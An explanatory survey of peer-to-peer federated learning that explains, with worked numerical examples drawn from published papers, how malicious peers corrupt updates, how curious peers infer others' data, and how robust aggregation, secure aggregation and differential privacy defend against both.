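# Peer-to-peer federated learning that resists both malicious and curious participants

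## What are the two threats in peer-to-peer federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks, hold and do not want to pool. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only an update, which is either the model's new parameters (the numbers that make up the model) or a gradient (how the model's error changes as each parameter changes). Normally a central server collects and averages the updates. In peer-to-peer federated learning there is no server, and the participants, or peers, send their updates directly to one another.

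Peer-to-peer federated learning faces two threats. Malicious peers may send corrupted updates and spoil the model for everybody. Curious peers may follow the protocol but try to infer other peers' data from the updates they receive. Each threat has a large literature, but few protocols deal with both, and most of those are recent.

### A training round with and without a server

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning with phones in mind. People's photos and typed messages would make good training data, but few people would want them in a company's data centre. In each round of the paper's algorithm, federated averaging, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the devices. Each device runs gradient descent on its own data, repeatedly computing a gradient and moving the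 parameters a small step against it, then returns the updated parameters. The server averages them, weighting each device by its number of examples, and uses the average as the model for the next round.

The raw data never leave the device, but the update can still reveal them. For example, McMahan and colleagues noted that if the model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

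The standard round without a server comes from Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*. Every peer $i$ keeps its own copy $x_i$ of the parameters. In each round it

1. computes a gradient $g_i$ on a random sample of its own data,
2. exchanges parameters with its neighbours in the network and takes a weighted average of theirs and its own,
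3. moves that average a small step against the gradient.

In symbols,

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_{j} W_{ij}\, x_j - \gamma\, g_i ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that peer $i$ gives to peer $j$, zero if the two have no link. A peer's weights add up to one. Peers can also take the gradient step first and exchange the result afterwards, and Lian and colleagues' analysis covers that order too. Either way there is no global model at any point. There are $n$ models, one per peer, and the averaging pulls them together.

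How quickly it does so depends on which peers are connected. If every peer is connected to every other, they all have the same average after a single exchange. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, point out that the procedure is then functionally equivalent to federated averaging with every user taking part in every round. However, each peer must send $n-1$ messages per round. In a sparse network each peer has only a few neighbours, and on a ring it has two, however many peers there are. The speed advantage over using a server comes from this sparsity. On slow connections, Lian and colleagues measured their algorithm running up to ten times as fast as a well-optimised version with a server.

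In a sparse network, information spreads by gossip averaging, in which each peer repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours'. If four peers on a ring start with the values 0, 0, 0 and 12, they hold 4, 0, 4 and 4 after one exchange and 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 and 4 after two. Further exchanges bring them closer to 3, the true average. A peer has less influence on peers farther away. Pasquini and colleagues calculate that in a chain of five peers, an update from one end reaches the other with a weight of only 1/54. The general rule for honest peers, given in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), is that the squared distance from the average shrinks by at least a fixed factor per exchange. The factor depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, a number that is small when only a few links hold the network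 together.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that someone has to choose the model, the algorithm and the settings before training starts, so a peer-to-peer system can still depend on a central authority for its setup.

### Byzantine peers and curious peers

A Byzantine peer may send anything. The word comes from distributed computing and covers accidents as well as attacks, such as software bugs, corrupted data and hacked phones. Protocol designers plan for the worst case. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2020) assumes a single adversary who controls all $f$ Byzantine peers, knows the algorithm and the data, and can send different messages to different recipients. The adversary cannot alter or forge honest peers' messages, but honest peers do not know which of the others are honest.

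This adversary can easily manipulate plain averaging. Suppose three honest peers hold the values 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2, and a fourth peer is Byzantine. If it sends 94, the mean becomes 25, and it could produce any other mean just as easily. It can also send 94 to one honest peer and −106 to another, who then compute 25 and −25 and no longer agree. In a sparse network, the victims pass their corrupted values on to peers who have no link to the attacker. The attacker can also send nothing, which leaves a protocol that requires every message waiting forever.

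An honest-but-curious peer (a curious peer, for short) follows the protocol exactly, but then studies every message it has received to learn about other peers' training data. For instance, it may test whether a certain record was in another peer's data, or try to reconstruct the record itself. It does this on its own machine, so other peers can't tell it apart from an honest peer and exclude it. The only defence is to limit what it can learn from the messages.

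Peers of either kind may collude. Byzantine peers coordinate the false information they send, and curious peers pool what they have seen, which matters when a protocol hides a value by splitting it among several peers. A peer may also be both Byzantine and curious. *Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a protocol for peer-to-peer learning, explicitly lets the two groups overlap. This combination is worse than having the two threats separately, because a peer willing to break the protocol can do so to learn more. Pasquini and colleagues built such attacks, in which a malicious peer first steers an honest peer's model and then extracts more information from the updates that follow. A privacy proof that assumes every peer follows the protocol does not apply to such a peer.

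### What changes when the server goes

When a server coordinates federated learning, only the server receives the individual updates, and the participants receive the average. In a peer-to-peer network without further protection, every peer receives its neighbours' raw updates each round. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that an ordinary peer can become as powerful an attacker as the server. In a fully connected network of 100 peers, each update goes to 99 parties that could try to extract private information from it, instead of one.

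The server was also the one place where someone could check updates on behalf of everyone. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) calls it a gatekeeper, though one that may be compromised. Without a server, peers are responsible for their own security and privacy, as *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2026) notes. Each peer has to filter updates itself, using only those it received, and two honest peers may hold different versions of the same Byzantine peer's update.

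A peer does have an advantage over a server, because it can trust its own update and use it as a reference for judging the others. A server holds no data, so it has no update of its own to compare against. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) mentions this difference.

### What counts as robust

No rule can promise the exact average of the honest updates when some of the inputs are lies. The usual definition, from Allouah and colleagues, asks for an error in proportion to how much the honest updates differ anyway. Let $F$ be an aggregation rule that takes $n$ updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns one. It is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all inputs and for every group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

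$$\left\| F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left\| x_i - \bar{x}_S \right\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. Read $S$ as the honest peers. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every possible $S$ because the rule has no information about who is honest.

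For the same values 1, 2, 3 and 94, with $f = 1$, the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 2.5. The squared error is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.67, so the error is about 0.37 times the variance in this example. The plain mean has a squared error of 529, which the attacker can raise without limit, so no $\kappa$ can bound its error. If all honest peers send the same value, their variance is zero and a robust rule must return exactly that value.

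This last case also shows why Byzantine peers must be a minority. Suppose two of four peers send 0 and the other two send 1, with $f = 2$. The rule must return 0 if the first pair is honest and 1 if the second pair is honest, but no rule can do both with the same inputs. When fewer than half the peers are Byzantine, the guarantee weakens gradually as $f$ grows. Allouah and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$, which for ten peers is 1/8 with one Byzantine peer and 2 with four.

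The spread on the right-hand side also affects the trained model. Honest peers with different data send different gradients, and researchers measure this heterogeneity by a number $G$, defined so that the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean is at most $G^2$. Allouah and colleagues consider gradient descent with a server, in which an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule replaces the average. The gradient of the honest peers' average loss, which would be zero in a perfectly trained model, then has squared length at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that vanishes as training goes on. No algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$, because an honest peer with unusual data looks much like a malicious peer whose gradients are only moderately wrong.

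Without a server, peers apply the aggregation rule to different lists of updates rather than one shared list, so they also need a guarantee that their models stay close together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the combined requirement averaging agreement. The honest peers' vectors must end up near one another, and their average must not drift from its initial value by more than a constant times the largest initial distance between two honest peers' vectors.

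Peers that must agree without a trusted server can tolerate fewer Byzantine participants. With a trusted server, any number $f$ of Byzantine peers below half of the total $n$ can be tolerated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues need $n \ge 3f+1$, so fewer than a third of the peers may be Byzantine, and they prove that no method can tolerate more when messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. Gaucher and colleagues find the same limit of one third for synchronised gossip in fully connected networks. In sparse networks, the total number of Byzantine peers is not very informative by itself. Their result there depends on how much weight Byzantine neighbours carry around any one honest peer, relative to the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. On a ring, one Byzantine neighbour supplies half of the messages an honest peer receives, and *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust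 than Federated Learning?* (2023) identifies the ring as a layout on which a whole class of robust rules fails.

### Hiding the messages

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes two privacy concerns. The first is whether anyone sees the inputs or intermediate values while the peers compute a result, and the second is how much the result itself reveals.

Cryptography takes care of the computation. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), a group of parties evaluates an agreed function of their private inputs, and each party learns its own output and nothing else. Cryptographers have known for decades that this is possible for any function, even if some parties cheat, but the general-purpose protocols are often too slow to use. Secure aggregation is the special case in which the function is a sum. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation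 for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a version for phones and a server. Every pair of users agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like random noise. When the server adds them all up, the masks cancel and the true sum remains. (Their analysis assumes that all users follow the protocol, which is exactly what a Byzantine peer does not do.)

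If a phone loses its connection halfway, its masks stay in the sum and ruin it. Bonawitz and colleagues repair this with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces so that enough of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing. Suppose a peer wants to share the number 7 among three peers so that any two can recover it. It draws a random slope, say 3, and computes $7 + 3x$ for $x = 1, 2, 3$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are 10, 2 and 5. Two peers together have two points on the line, enough to work out its value at $x = 0$, which is 7. A single peer has one point, and a line passes through that point for every possible secret from 0 to 10, so the peer learns nothing about the secret. The threshold determines how many colluders the scheme withstands, and a worked example in *LightSecAgg* (2021) uses the same two-out-of-three arrangement against one curious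 user. In the phone protocol, users share their masks this way in advance, so the remaining users can help the server rebuild the masks of anyone who drops out.

Peers can also calculate with shares. If a second peer shares the number 1 with slope 5, the shares are 6, 0 and 5. Each of the three holders adds its two shares and again takes the remainder, which gives 5, 2 and 10. These lie on a line that passes through 8 at $x = 0$, so the holders have computed 7 + 1 without seeing either number. Addition needs no communication until the end, but comparing two hidden numbers takes much more work.

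Hidden inputs also let a Byzantine peer use one number in one step of a protocol and a different number in the next. A commitment prevents this by publishing a value that ties its sender to a number without revealing it. Xu and colleagues use the Pedersen commitment, $g^w h^r$, where $w$ is the hidden number, $r$ is a random number, and everybody knows $g$ and $h$.

With toy values $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, a peer commits to $w = 5$ with $r = 4$ by publishing 16, the remainder when $2^5 \cdot 3^4 = 2592$ is divided by 23. The 16 does not reveal the 5, because $w = 0$ with $r = 6$ also gives 16. To open the commitment, the peer announces 5 and 4, and the others repeat the calculation. With numbers this small, the peer could cheat by announcing 0 and 6 instead. Real systems use numbers so large that finding a second pair would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody has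 a practical method on conventional computers.

The product of two Pedersen commitments is a commitment to the sum of the two hidden numbers, so peers can check a total without opening the individual commitments. However, peers still need a broadcast channel that delivers the same commitment to everyone, and a Byzantine peer can still commit to a corrupted update.

### Limiting what the result gives away

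Differential privacy deals with the result. It is a property of a randomised procedure $M$, usually one that adds noise. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single contribution. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Including the contribution can raise the probability of any pattern an observer looks for in the output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor is about 1.1 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 2.7 for $\varepsilon = 1$. For $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

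The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as "a single contribution". Under record-level protection, $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, such as one patient in a hospital's files. Under peer-level protection (many papers say user-level), they differ in one peer's entire dataset, so an observer can hardly tell whether the hospital took part. Peer-level protection is much stronger. With $\delta = 0$, a record-level guarantee of $\varepsilon$ weakens to $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$ records, so a respectable $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per patient becomes 100 for a hospital with a thousand patients. Papers use both notions, so an $\varepsilon$ means little until the reader knows which one it refers to. *GISKARD* uses peer-level protection, while *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses record-level protection.

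Where noise must be added also depends on what the observer sees. If outsiders see only the finished model, noise in the model is enough. Allouah and colleagues assume a curious server, so they apply the definition to the full record of messages between each honest participant and that server. Peers who exchange updates in the clear are exposed in the same way to each of their neighbours, so each peer has to add local noise, meaning random noise that it mixes into its own update before sending it.

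Neither kind of privacy implies the other. Secure aggregation hides each update but reveals the exact sum. If three peers hold 5, 8 and 2, the sum is 15, and the peers with 8 and 2 can subtract their combined values to find the 5. *Distributed Differential Privacy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) states that learning only the sum does not amount to differential privacy, and *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) acknowledges that secure aggregation alone can clearly fail to provide it. Conversely, a trusted server could collect every update in the clear and publish a model with enough noise to make it differentially private, but the server would still have seen every update.

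Filtering out corrupted updates normally means comparing individual updates, but those same updates have to be hidden or have noise added to them to protect the data behind them.

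## What can a curious peer learn from the updates it receives?

How carefully peers must hide their updates depends on what a neighbour could extract from them. Researchers mostly study two attacks. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether another peer trained on it. In gradient inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a training record from a gradient. A curious server can run both attacks too. A curious peer in a sparse network receives fewer updates than a server would, but it can partly compensate by combining its neighbours' models and using what it knows about who averages with whom.

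### Two attacks on a single update

A model is usually more confident about examples it trained on than about new ones. If a hospital's model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99 for one patient's record but only around 0.7 for most similar records, that record was probably in the training data, so the hospital probably treated that patient. The attacker sets a confidence threshold and counts every record that scores above it as a member of the training set. If half of the candidate records are members, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and a higher success rate means the model leaks information about its training data. Pasquini and colleagues used a test of this kind that needs little compute, because they wanted to compare networks rather than build the strongest attack.

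For a simple enough model, gradient inversion is just division. If a layer computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ from an input $(x_1, x_2)$, its gradient is $\delta$ for $b$, $\delta x_1$ for $w_1$ and $\delta x_2$ for $w_2$, where $\delta$ is the rate at which the error changes with the layer's output. A peer that sends the gradient 0.5, 1 and 1.5 has revealed its input, since 1/0.5 = 2 and 1.5/0.5 = 3. If the peer averaged the gradient over several records, the division gives a blend of their inputs.

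Deeper networks don't allow this shortcut, so the attacker works by trial and error. As Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe it, the attacker starts from a guess, such as a random image, and computes the gradient that the shared model would produce for it. It then adjusts the image step by step to bring that gradient closer to the gradient $g$ it received:

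$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\; g\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(x,y)$ is its error on image $x$ with label $y$, and $d$ measures distance.

Researchers disagree about how well this attack works in practice. Valadi and colleagues tested it on modern image classifiers and three object detectors, and concluded that a curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from a modern system, even if each update comes from a single image. Only one detector, YOLOv8-nano, was vulnerable, and only when participants trained it in a mode meant for finished models. Their conclusion covers only images and excludes attackers who already have a generative model trained on similar data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists versions of the attack that work on large batches, use information built up over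 many rounds, or target language models. *TIGER* (2026) inverts the gradients of transformers, the architecture behind language models, and assumes an attacker who only observes.

The uncertainty has practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model together to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model weights, and the project ended without an extension.

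### Few neighbours or many

In a sparse network, a peer's model mostly reflects its own data and its neighbours' data, because updates from farther away arrive heavily diluted. Pasquini and colleagues call this local generalization. It helps membership inference, since it is easier to tell which records a model was trained on when the model fits its owner's data unusually well. Adding neighbours lessens the problem by mixing more of other peers' data into each model. But each new neighbour also sends a curious peer one more individual model to compare with the rest, an advantage that Pasquini and colleagues call system knowledge.

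Their main test network was a torus of 36 peers, a grid whose edges wrap around so that each peer has four neighbours. They also used random networks and a real social network of 32 people. The peers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL10, three collections of small labelled photographs, which the researchers divided evenly and at random. Because an overfitted model leaks more in either system, the researchers compared peer-to-peer and server-based learning at moments when the gap between training and test accuracy was the same.

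At equal gaps, a peer attacking its neighbours' models was more successful than a participant attacking the shared model in server-based learning. The neighbours' models leaked even when the gap was close to zero, and they leaked more than the shared model until all peers had nearly the same model. In random networks of 36 peers, leakage fell as the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 24. Leakage was worse in larger tori, with 64 or 128 peers but still four neighbours each, and when peers took two or three gradient steps between exchanges, as many systems do to save communication.

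A curious peer can do better by combining the models it holds. Each neighbour's model is roughly an average of many peers' contributions, so the attacker can try to undo the averaging. If it holds $m$ models, including its own, it estimates the contribution of victim $v$ as

$$m\,\theta_v - \sum_{u \neq v} \theta_u .$$

On the torus, $m$ is 5. If one parameter equals 4.2 in the victim's model and 4 in the other four models, the estimate is 5 × 4.2 − 16 = 5, so the victim's deviation from the others grows from 0.2 to 1. The attacker then runs membership inference on this exaggerated model.

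The subtraction works best late in training, when the other models are similar enough to stand in for everybody except the victim. Earlier, they differ too much and the estimate is mostly noise, so the attacker does better using the victim's model unmodified. The attacker can see how similar the models are, so it can tell when to switch to subtraction.

All of these peers kept the same neighbours throughout. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, simulated up to 150 peers that could change neighbours during training. Each peer had two neighbours at a time, and the attacker could wrongly flag at most 1% of the records that were not in the training data. The attacker found between 2% and 91.8% of the training records, depending on the dataset, when neighbours were fixed, and at most 20.3% when they changed.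 Having more neighbours also protected peers, and ten changing neighbours did so about as well as 25 fixed ones.

These results cover only half of the trade-off. The simulated attacker sees every peer's model from the start, so adding neighbours cannot increase its system knowledge, and it attacks each model separately rather than combining them. The experiments show that better mixing reduces what a single model reveals, which agrees with Pasquini and colleagues' findings on local generalization.

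Touat and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much a model leaks. On a dataset of shopping records, models with the same gap leaked very different amounts, and models that overfitted early on kept leaking after the gap had closed. This weakens the case for comparing two systems at equal gaps. A 2025 information-theoretic analysis by Changlong Ji, Qiongxiu Li and two co-authors even concluded that peer-to-peer learning is the more private of the two, though it assumed that all peers have similar data and fixed neighbours.

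Real peers seldom have similar data. When Touat and colleagues gave peers different mixes of labels, membership inference became much more accurate, and changing neighbours never fully offset the increase. Heterogeneous data therefore harms privacy as well as limiting how well robust aggregation can work.

A received model may also let an attacker work out whose data it was trained on. Biswas, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*, tested an attacker that knows how a training set was divided and has to guess which part a given peer holds. Adding noise to the models lowered the attacker's success rate by up to 52 percentage points, so in the setting with the largest drop, it must have been right at least 52% of the time without noise.

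### Recovering a neighbour's exact gradient

Gradient inversion requires a gradient, but in the version of the protocol that Pasquini and colleagues study, the victim sends its neighbours the model it has after its gradient step, $\theta_v - \gamma g_v$. To extract $g_v$, the attacker has to know $\theta_v$, the victim's model before that step. $\theta_v$ is easy to know in the first round if everyone begins with the same parameters, and again at the end of training, when all models have become equal.

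Pasquini and colleagues point out that recovering the victim's gradient is just as easy in any other round if the attacker is linked to all of the victim's neighbours. The victim starts each round from the average of its own message and those it received in the previous round, and the attacker has all of these messages too. If they contain the values 6, 3 and 3 for some parameter, the victim starts from 4. If it then sends 3.9 and the step size is 0.1, its gradient was exactly (4 − 3.9) / 0.1 = 1.

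If the attacker doesn't know who the victim's neighbours are, it can guess by averaging different subsets of the previous round's messages and picking the subset whose average is closest to what the victim sent. This works because a gradient step is normally small. Two consecutive rounds of contact are enough, so changing neighbours often is only a partial defence.

With gradients obtained in this way, Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed recognisable CIFAR-10 images from batches of 16. An attacker who has these gradients is in the same position as a curious server, so Valadi and colleagues' doubts about inverting gradients from modern image models apply here too, as do the newer attacks on text. If peers may choose their own neighbours, any of them can connect to everyone and collect everyone's gradients.

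### Peers several links away

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) shows that a peer's private values are often exposed even to peers that are not its neighbours, although the values reach them only after repeated averaging. The attack treats each message as a linear equation in the peers' private values.

Consider four peers in a row, 0–1–2–3, with the private values 2, 5, 8 and 11. In each round of gossip averaging, a peer gives each neighbour's value a weight of 1/3 and its own value the remaining weight, which is 1/3 for the two peers in the middle and 2/3 for the two at the ends. Peer 0 is curious and knows these weights. It receives messages only from peer 1:

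| Message | Value | In terms of the private values |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | $x_1$ |
| Second | 5 | $(x_0 + x_1 + x_2)/3$ |
| Third | 16/3 | $(3x_0 + 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)/9$ |

The first message is peer 1's private value. Peer 0 knows its own value, 2, so the second message gives $x_2 = 15 - 2 - 5 = 8$. The third gives $x_3 = 48 - 6 - 15 - 16 = 11$. After three messages from a single neighbour, peer 0 knows every private value in the network, including that of a peer three links away.

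Some networks do hide values. If peers 2 and 3 were both linked to peer 1 and to nobody else, swapping their values would leave every message the same, and peer 0 could learn only their sum. In general, the message that neighbour $v$ sends after $t$ rounds of averaging is

$$\sum_j (W^t)_{vj}\, x_j ,$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights. The attacker collects these equations and solves them by ordinary elimination. The coefficients depend only on the network, so anyone who knows $W$ can work out in advance which peers are exposed.

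El Mrini and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting from a network's shape how much a curious peer can learn. Adding one peer to a small network can expose everybody in it, and adding another can protect most of them again. In random networks, a single curious peer typically recovered many values from beyond its own neighbourhood, while in Facebook friendship networks it mostly recovered values from its own social cluster. Attackers with more neighbours tended to recover a larger share of values (rank correlation 0.94).

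Training makes the attack harder because a peer's gradient changes from round to round, so each round adds new unknowns to the equations. El Mrini and colleagues handle this by treating each gradient as a constant plus random noise. The attacker removes its own contributions from the messages, estimates the constant part by least squares, and feeds the result to an existing inversion attack.

The test used a line of 31 peers with the attacker at one end. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10, for which inversion is the simple division described above, the attacker obtained informative images from peers up to 28 links away. With a small neural network and pictures of handwritten digits, it obtained them from peers up to 26 links away.

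These distances are impressive, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Each peer held a single training example. The attacker knew the whole network and all the weights, which El Mrini and colleagues consider realistic because collaborations such as those between hospitals are often public. The attacks also require gradients to change slowly, so the logistic-regression attack began when training was nearly finished, and the experiments used very small step sizes (one millionth in the handwritten-digit test). With larger steps, the reconstructions failed. A typical training run would leak less over such distances.

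Some protocols average several times after each gradient step to bring the peers' models closer together. This common design choice helps the attacker, however, because the gradients stay fixed during the extra exchanges, which give it more equations without any new unknowns. If the attacker knows the weights in every round, changing neighbours may help it too, because it then receives messages directly from more peers. Touat and colleagues found the opposite for attacks on one model at a time.

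### When peers see only sums

Secure aggregation among neighbours would hide the individual messages and show each peer only its new average, so a curious peer could not compare its neighbours' models. El Mrini and colleagues note that this does not stop their attack on gossip averaging, because the new average is still a known combination of private values.

The four peers in a row show why. This time, let peer 1 be curious, and let it see only its own value after each of three rounds: 5, 16/3 and 50/9. It removes its own private value, 5, from the corresponding equations and has

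$$x_0 + x_2 = 10, \qquad 3x_0 + 2x_2 + x_3 = 33, \qquad 9x_0 + 6x_2 + 4x_3 = 110 .$$

The only solution is 2, 8 and 11. Without secure aggregation, peer 1 would have needed two rounds to learn the same values, so the cryptography delayed peer 1 by one round.

Colluding peers can succeed with even less knowledge. Suppose three of them obtain the sums $A + B = 7$, $B + C = 13$ and $A + C = 10$, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are private values. Adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives $2A = 4$, so $A = 2$, $B = 5$ and $C = 8$. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) found that in random neighbourhoods of 18 peers, three colluders recovered at least one private value 11% of the time, after an average of 8.8 sums each. The size of the rest of the network made no difference.

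Dekker and colleagues also prove a limit on such attacks. If the shortest cycle in the network has $2k$ links, fewer than $k$ colluders can never recover an exact value, and in a network without cycles no number of colluders can. The theorem assumes that attackers know only the sums and who contributed to them. In the previous example, peer 1 also knew the averaging weights, and so knew how each round's values followed from those of the round before. This let it recover everything on its own, even though four peers in a row form no cycle. A network without cycles therefore gives little protection if peers use fixed, public weights.

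Hiding the weights may not be enough either. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) recover updates without knowing the weights. (Two of the co-authors, Ji and Li, had argued in 2025 that peer-to-peer learning is the more private option.) The attack relies on averaging weights being simple fractions, as they usually are. If a colluder's average contains a quarter of peer A's model and half of peer B's, multiplying that part by four gives A + 2B. The same small whole numbers, 1 and 2, apply to every parameter in the model, and other colluders see different combinations of the same models. The attackers use lattice reduction, a technique from codebreaking, to search for small whole numbers that fit all of these observations.

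In simulated networks of 10 peers and 20 links, with 60% of the peers colluding, the search found all the correct weights in 98% of trials. It also returned many wrong candidates, averaging about 1,500 in total, which the colluders must narrow down using what they know about the network. With 80% colluding, about 18 candidates were left. In networks of 20 peers with 70% colluding, the success rate was 72%. Wrong candidates can also be informative, because many still produced recognisable images. In a test on tweets, the attackers recovered "Where are all the banana slugs?" word for word.

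The attack works only if the part of the network it targets has at least as many colluders as honest peers. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when all peers have started from the same parameters. In later rounds, it recovers the victims' models but not their gradients. A high share of colluders is more plausible among curious peers than among Byzantine ones, because training runs normally with any number of curious peers. Local noise doesn't prevent the attack from finding the weights, so any protection has to come from the noise that remains in the recovered updates.

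Attackers that can choose their neighbours need only subtraction to recover a victim's model. Pasquini and colleagues describe two colluding peers, one of which connects to a group that includes the victim and the other to the same group without the victim. Each receives the sum of its group's models, and the difference between the two sums is the victim's model. The attack can work even if every peer is connected to every other. Practical secure aggregation has to tolerate lost connections, so one of the two attackers can break the protocol by pretending that the victim has dropped out.

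Pasquini and colleagues conclude that, with existing defences, peers can be as private as participants in server-based learning only in a fully connected network with secure aggregation. Each peer then averages over all peers' models, which removes local generalization, and nobody sees individual models. Yu and colleagues provide some support for this. In a fully connected network with equal weights, all colluders see the same sum, so they gain nothing by sharing what they see. But every peer would then have to handle as much communication as a server, in addition to the computation for the cryptography, and Pasquini and colleagues see no practical advantage over using a server. Researchers have since contested that conclusion with new cryptographic designs, for example by letting small committees of peers combine hidden updates for the whole network.

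### Robust aggregation can increase leakage

Filtering out corrupted updates does not protect privacy and can weaken it. Pasquini and colleagues tested self-centred clipping, a rule that limits how far any neighbour can pull a peer's model away from its current value. If a peer's parameter is 4, a neighbour sends 10 and the limit is 1, the peer treats the message as a 5. Clipping limits the influence of honest neighbours as well as attackers, so the model stays closer to the peer's own data, which is another case of local generalization.

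A malicious peer can exploit this with what Pasquini and colleagues call an echo attack. It estimates the victim's contribution by the subtraction described earlier and sends it back, so the victim's model fits the victim's data more and more closely. On the 36-peer torus with CIFAR-100 and no clipping, the gap between training and test accuracy was on average about ten times as large for the victim as for other peers. In a test on CIFAR-10, the echo attack tended to extract more with clipping than without it, because the defence and the attack both push the victim's model towards its own data. This effect disappears only when the clipping limit is so tight that each peer is practically training alone.

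Pasquini and colleagues argue that robust rules in general protect peers by giving more weight to their own models. They demonstrated the problem only for this rule. A rule that gives a peer's own model no special weight, such as the trimmed mean, may not have the same problem.

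## How do peers filter out corrupted updates?

Suppose five peers send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for one model parameter, and the peer that sent 100 is Byzantine. The honest peers' mean is 1.0, but the mean of all five values is 20.8. The trimmed mean with $f = 1$ drops 0.9 and 100 and averages the rest, which gives about 1.03.

To trim, a peer must know which values are the largest and smallest. If a protocol reveals only the sum, 104, the peer can't tell which value to drop, or even whether any value is corrupted, because five honest peers with the values 20, 20.5, 21, 21 and 21.5 would produce the same sum.

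Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that changing the weights in the average doesn't stop a Byzantine peer from controlling the result. If the Byzantine peer's value has weight $\lambda$ and the honest peers' weighted values add up to $h$, it can produce any result $u$ by sending $(u-h)/\lambda$. A smaller weight only means it has to send a larger number. A robust rule therefore has to treat each update according to how it compares with something else.

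### One parameter at a time

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately: the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter, which is 1.0 in the example. As long as fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine, the median always stays within the range of the honest values.

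Yin and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy an attack costs when all honest peers have similar data. Let each of $n$ peers hold $s$ records, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of the peers be Byzantine. For models whose error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, training with the trimmed mean misses the best parameters by about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. No algorithm can do better. The second term shrinks as more peers join, but the first does not, so recruiting peers doesn't dilute the attack if the Byzantine share stays the same. The median has an additional error of about $1/s$, which matters when peers are many and each has few records.

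### Comparing whole updates

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares complete updates instead of single parameters. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, and outputs the update with the lowest score. In the example, $n-f-2 = 2$. The two peers with 1.0 each score 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, those with 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the attacker scores about 19,600, so Krum outputs 1.0.

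Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers working together could beat a score that counted the distances to all other updates. The first attacker would send a distant value, which would not be selected but would move the mean, and the second would send the mean itself. Suppose a sixth peer sends 20.8, the mean of the other five values. The mean of all six is then also 20.8, and since the mean has the smallest total squared distance to a set of values, 20.8 would win. Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers requires $n > 2f+2$, so with two attackers it needs at least seven peers.

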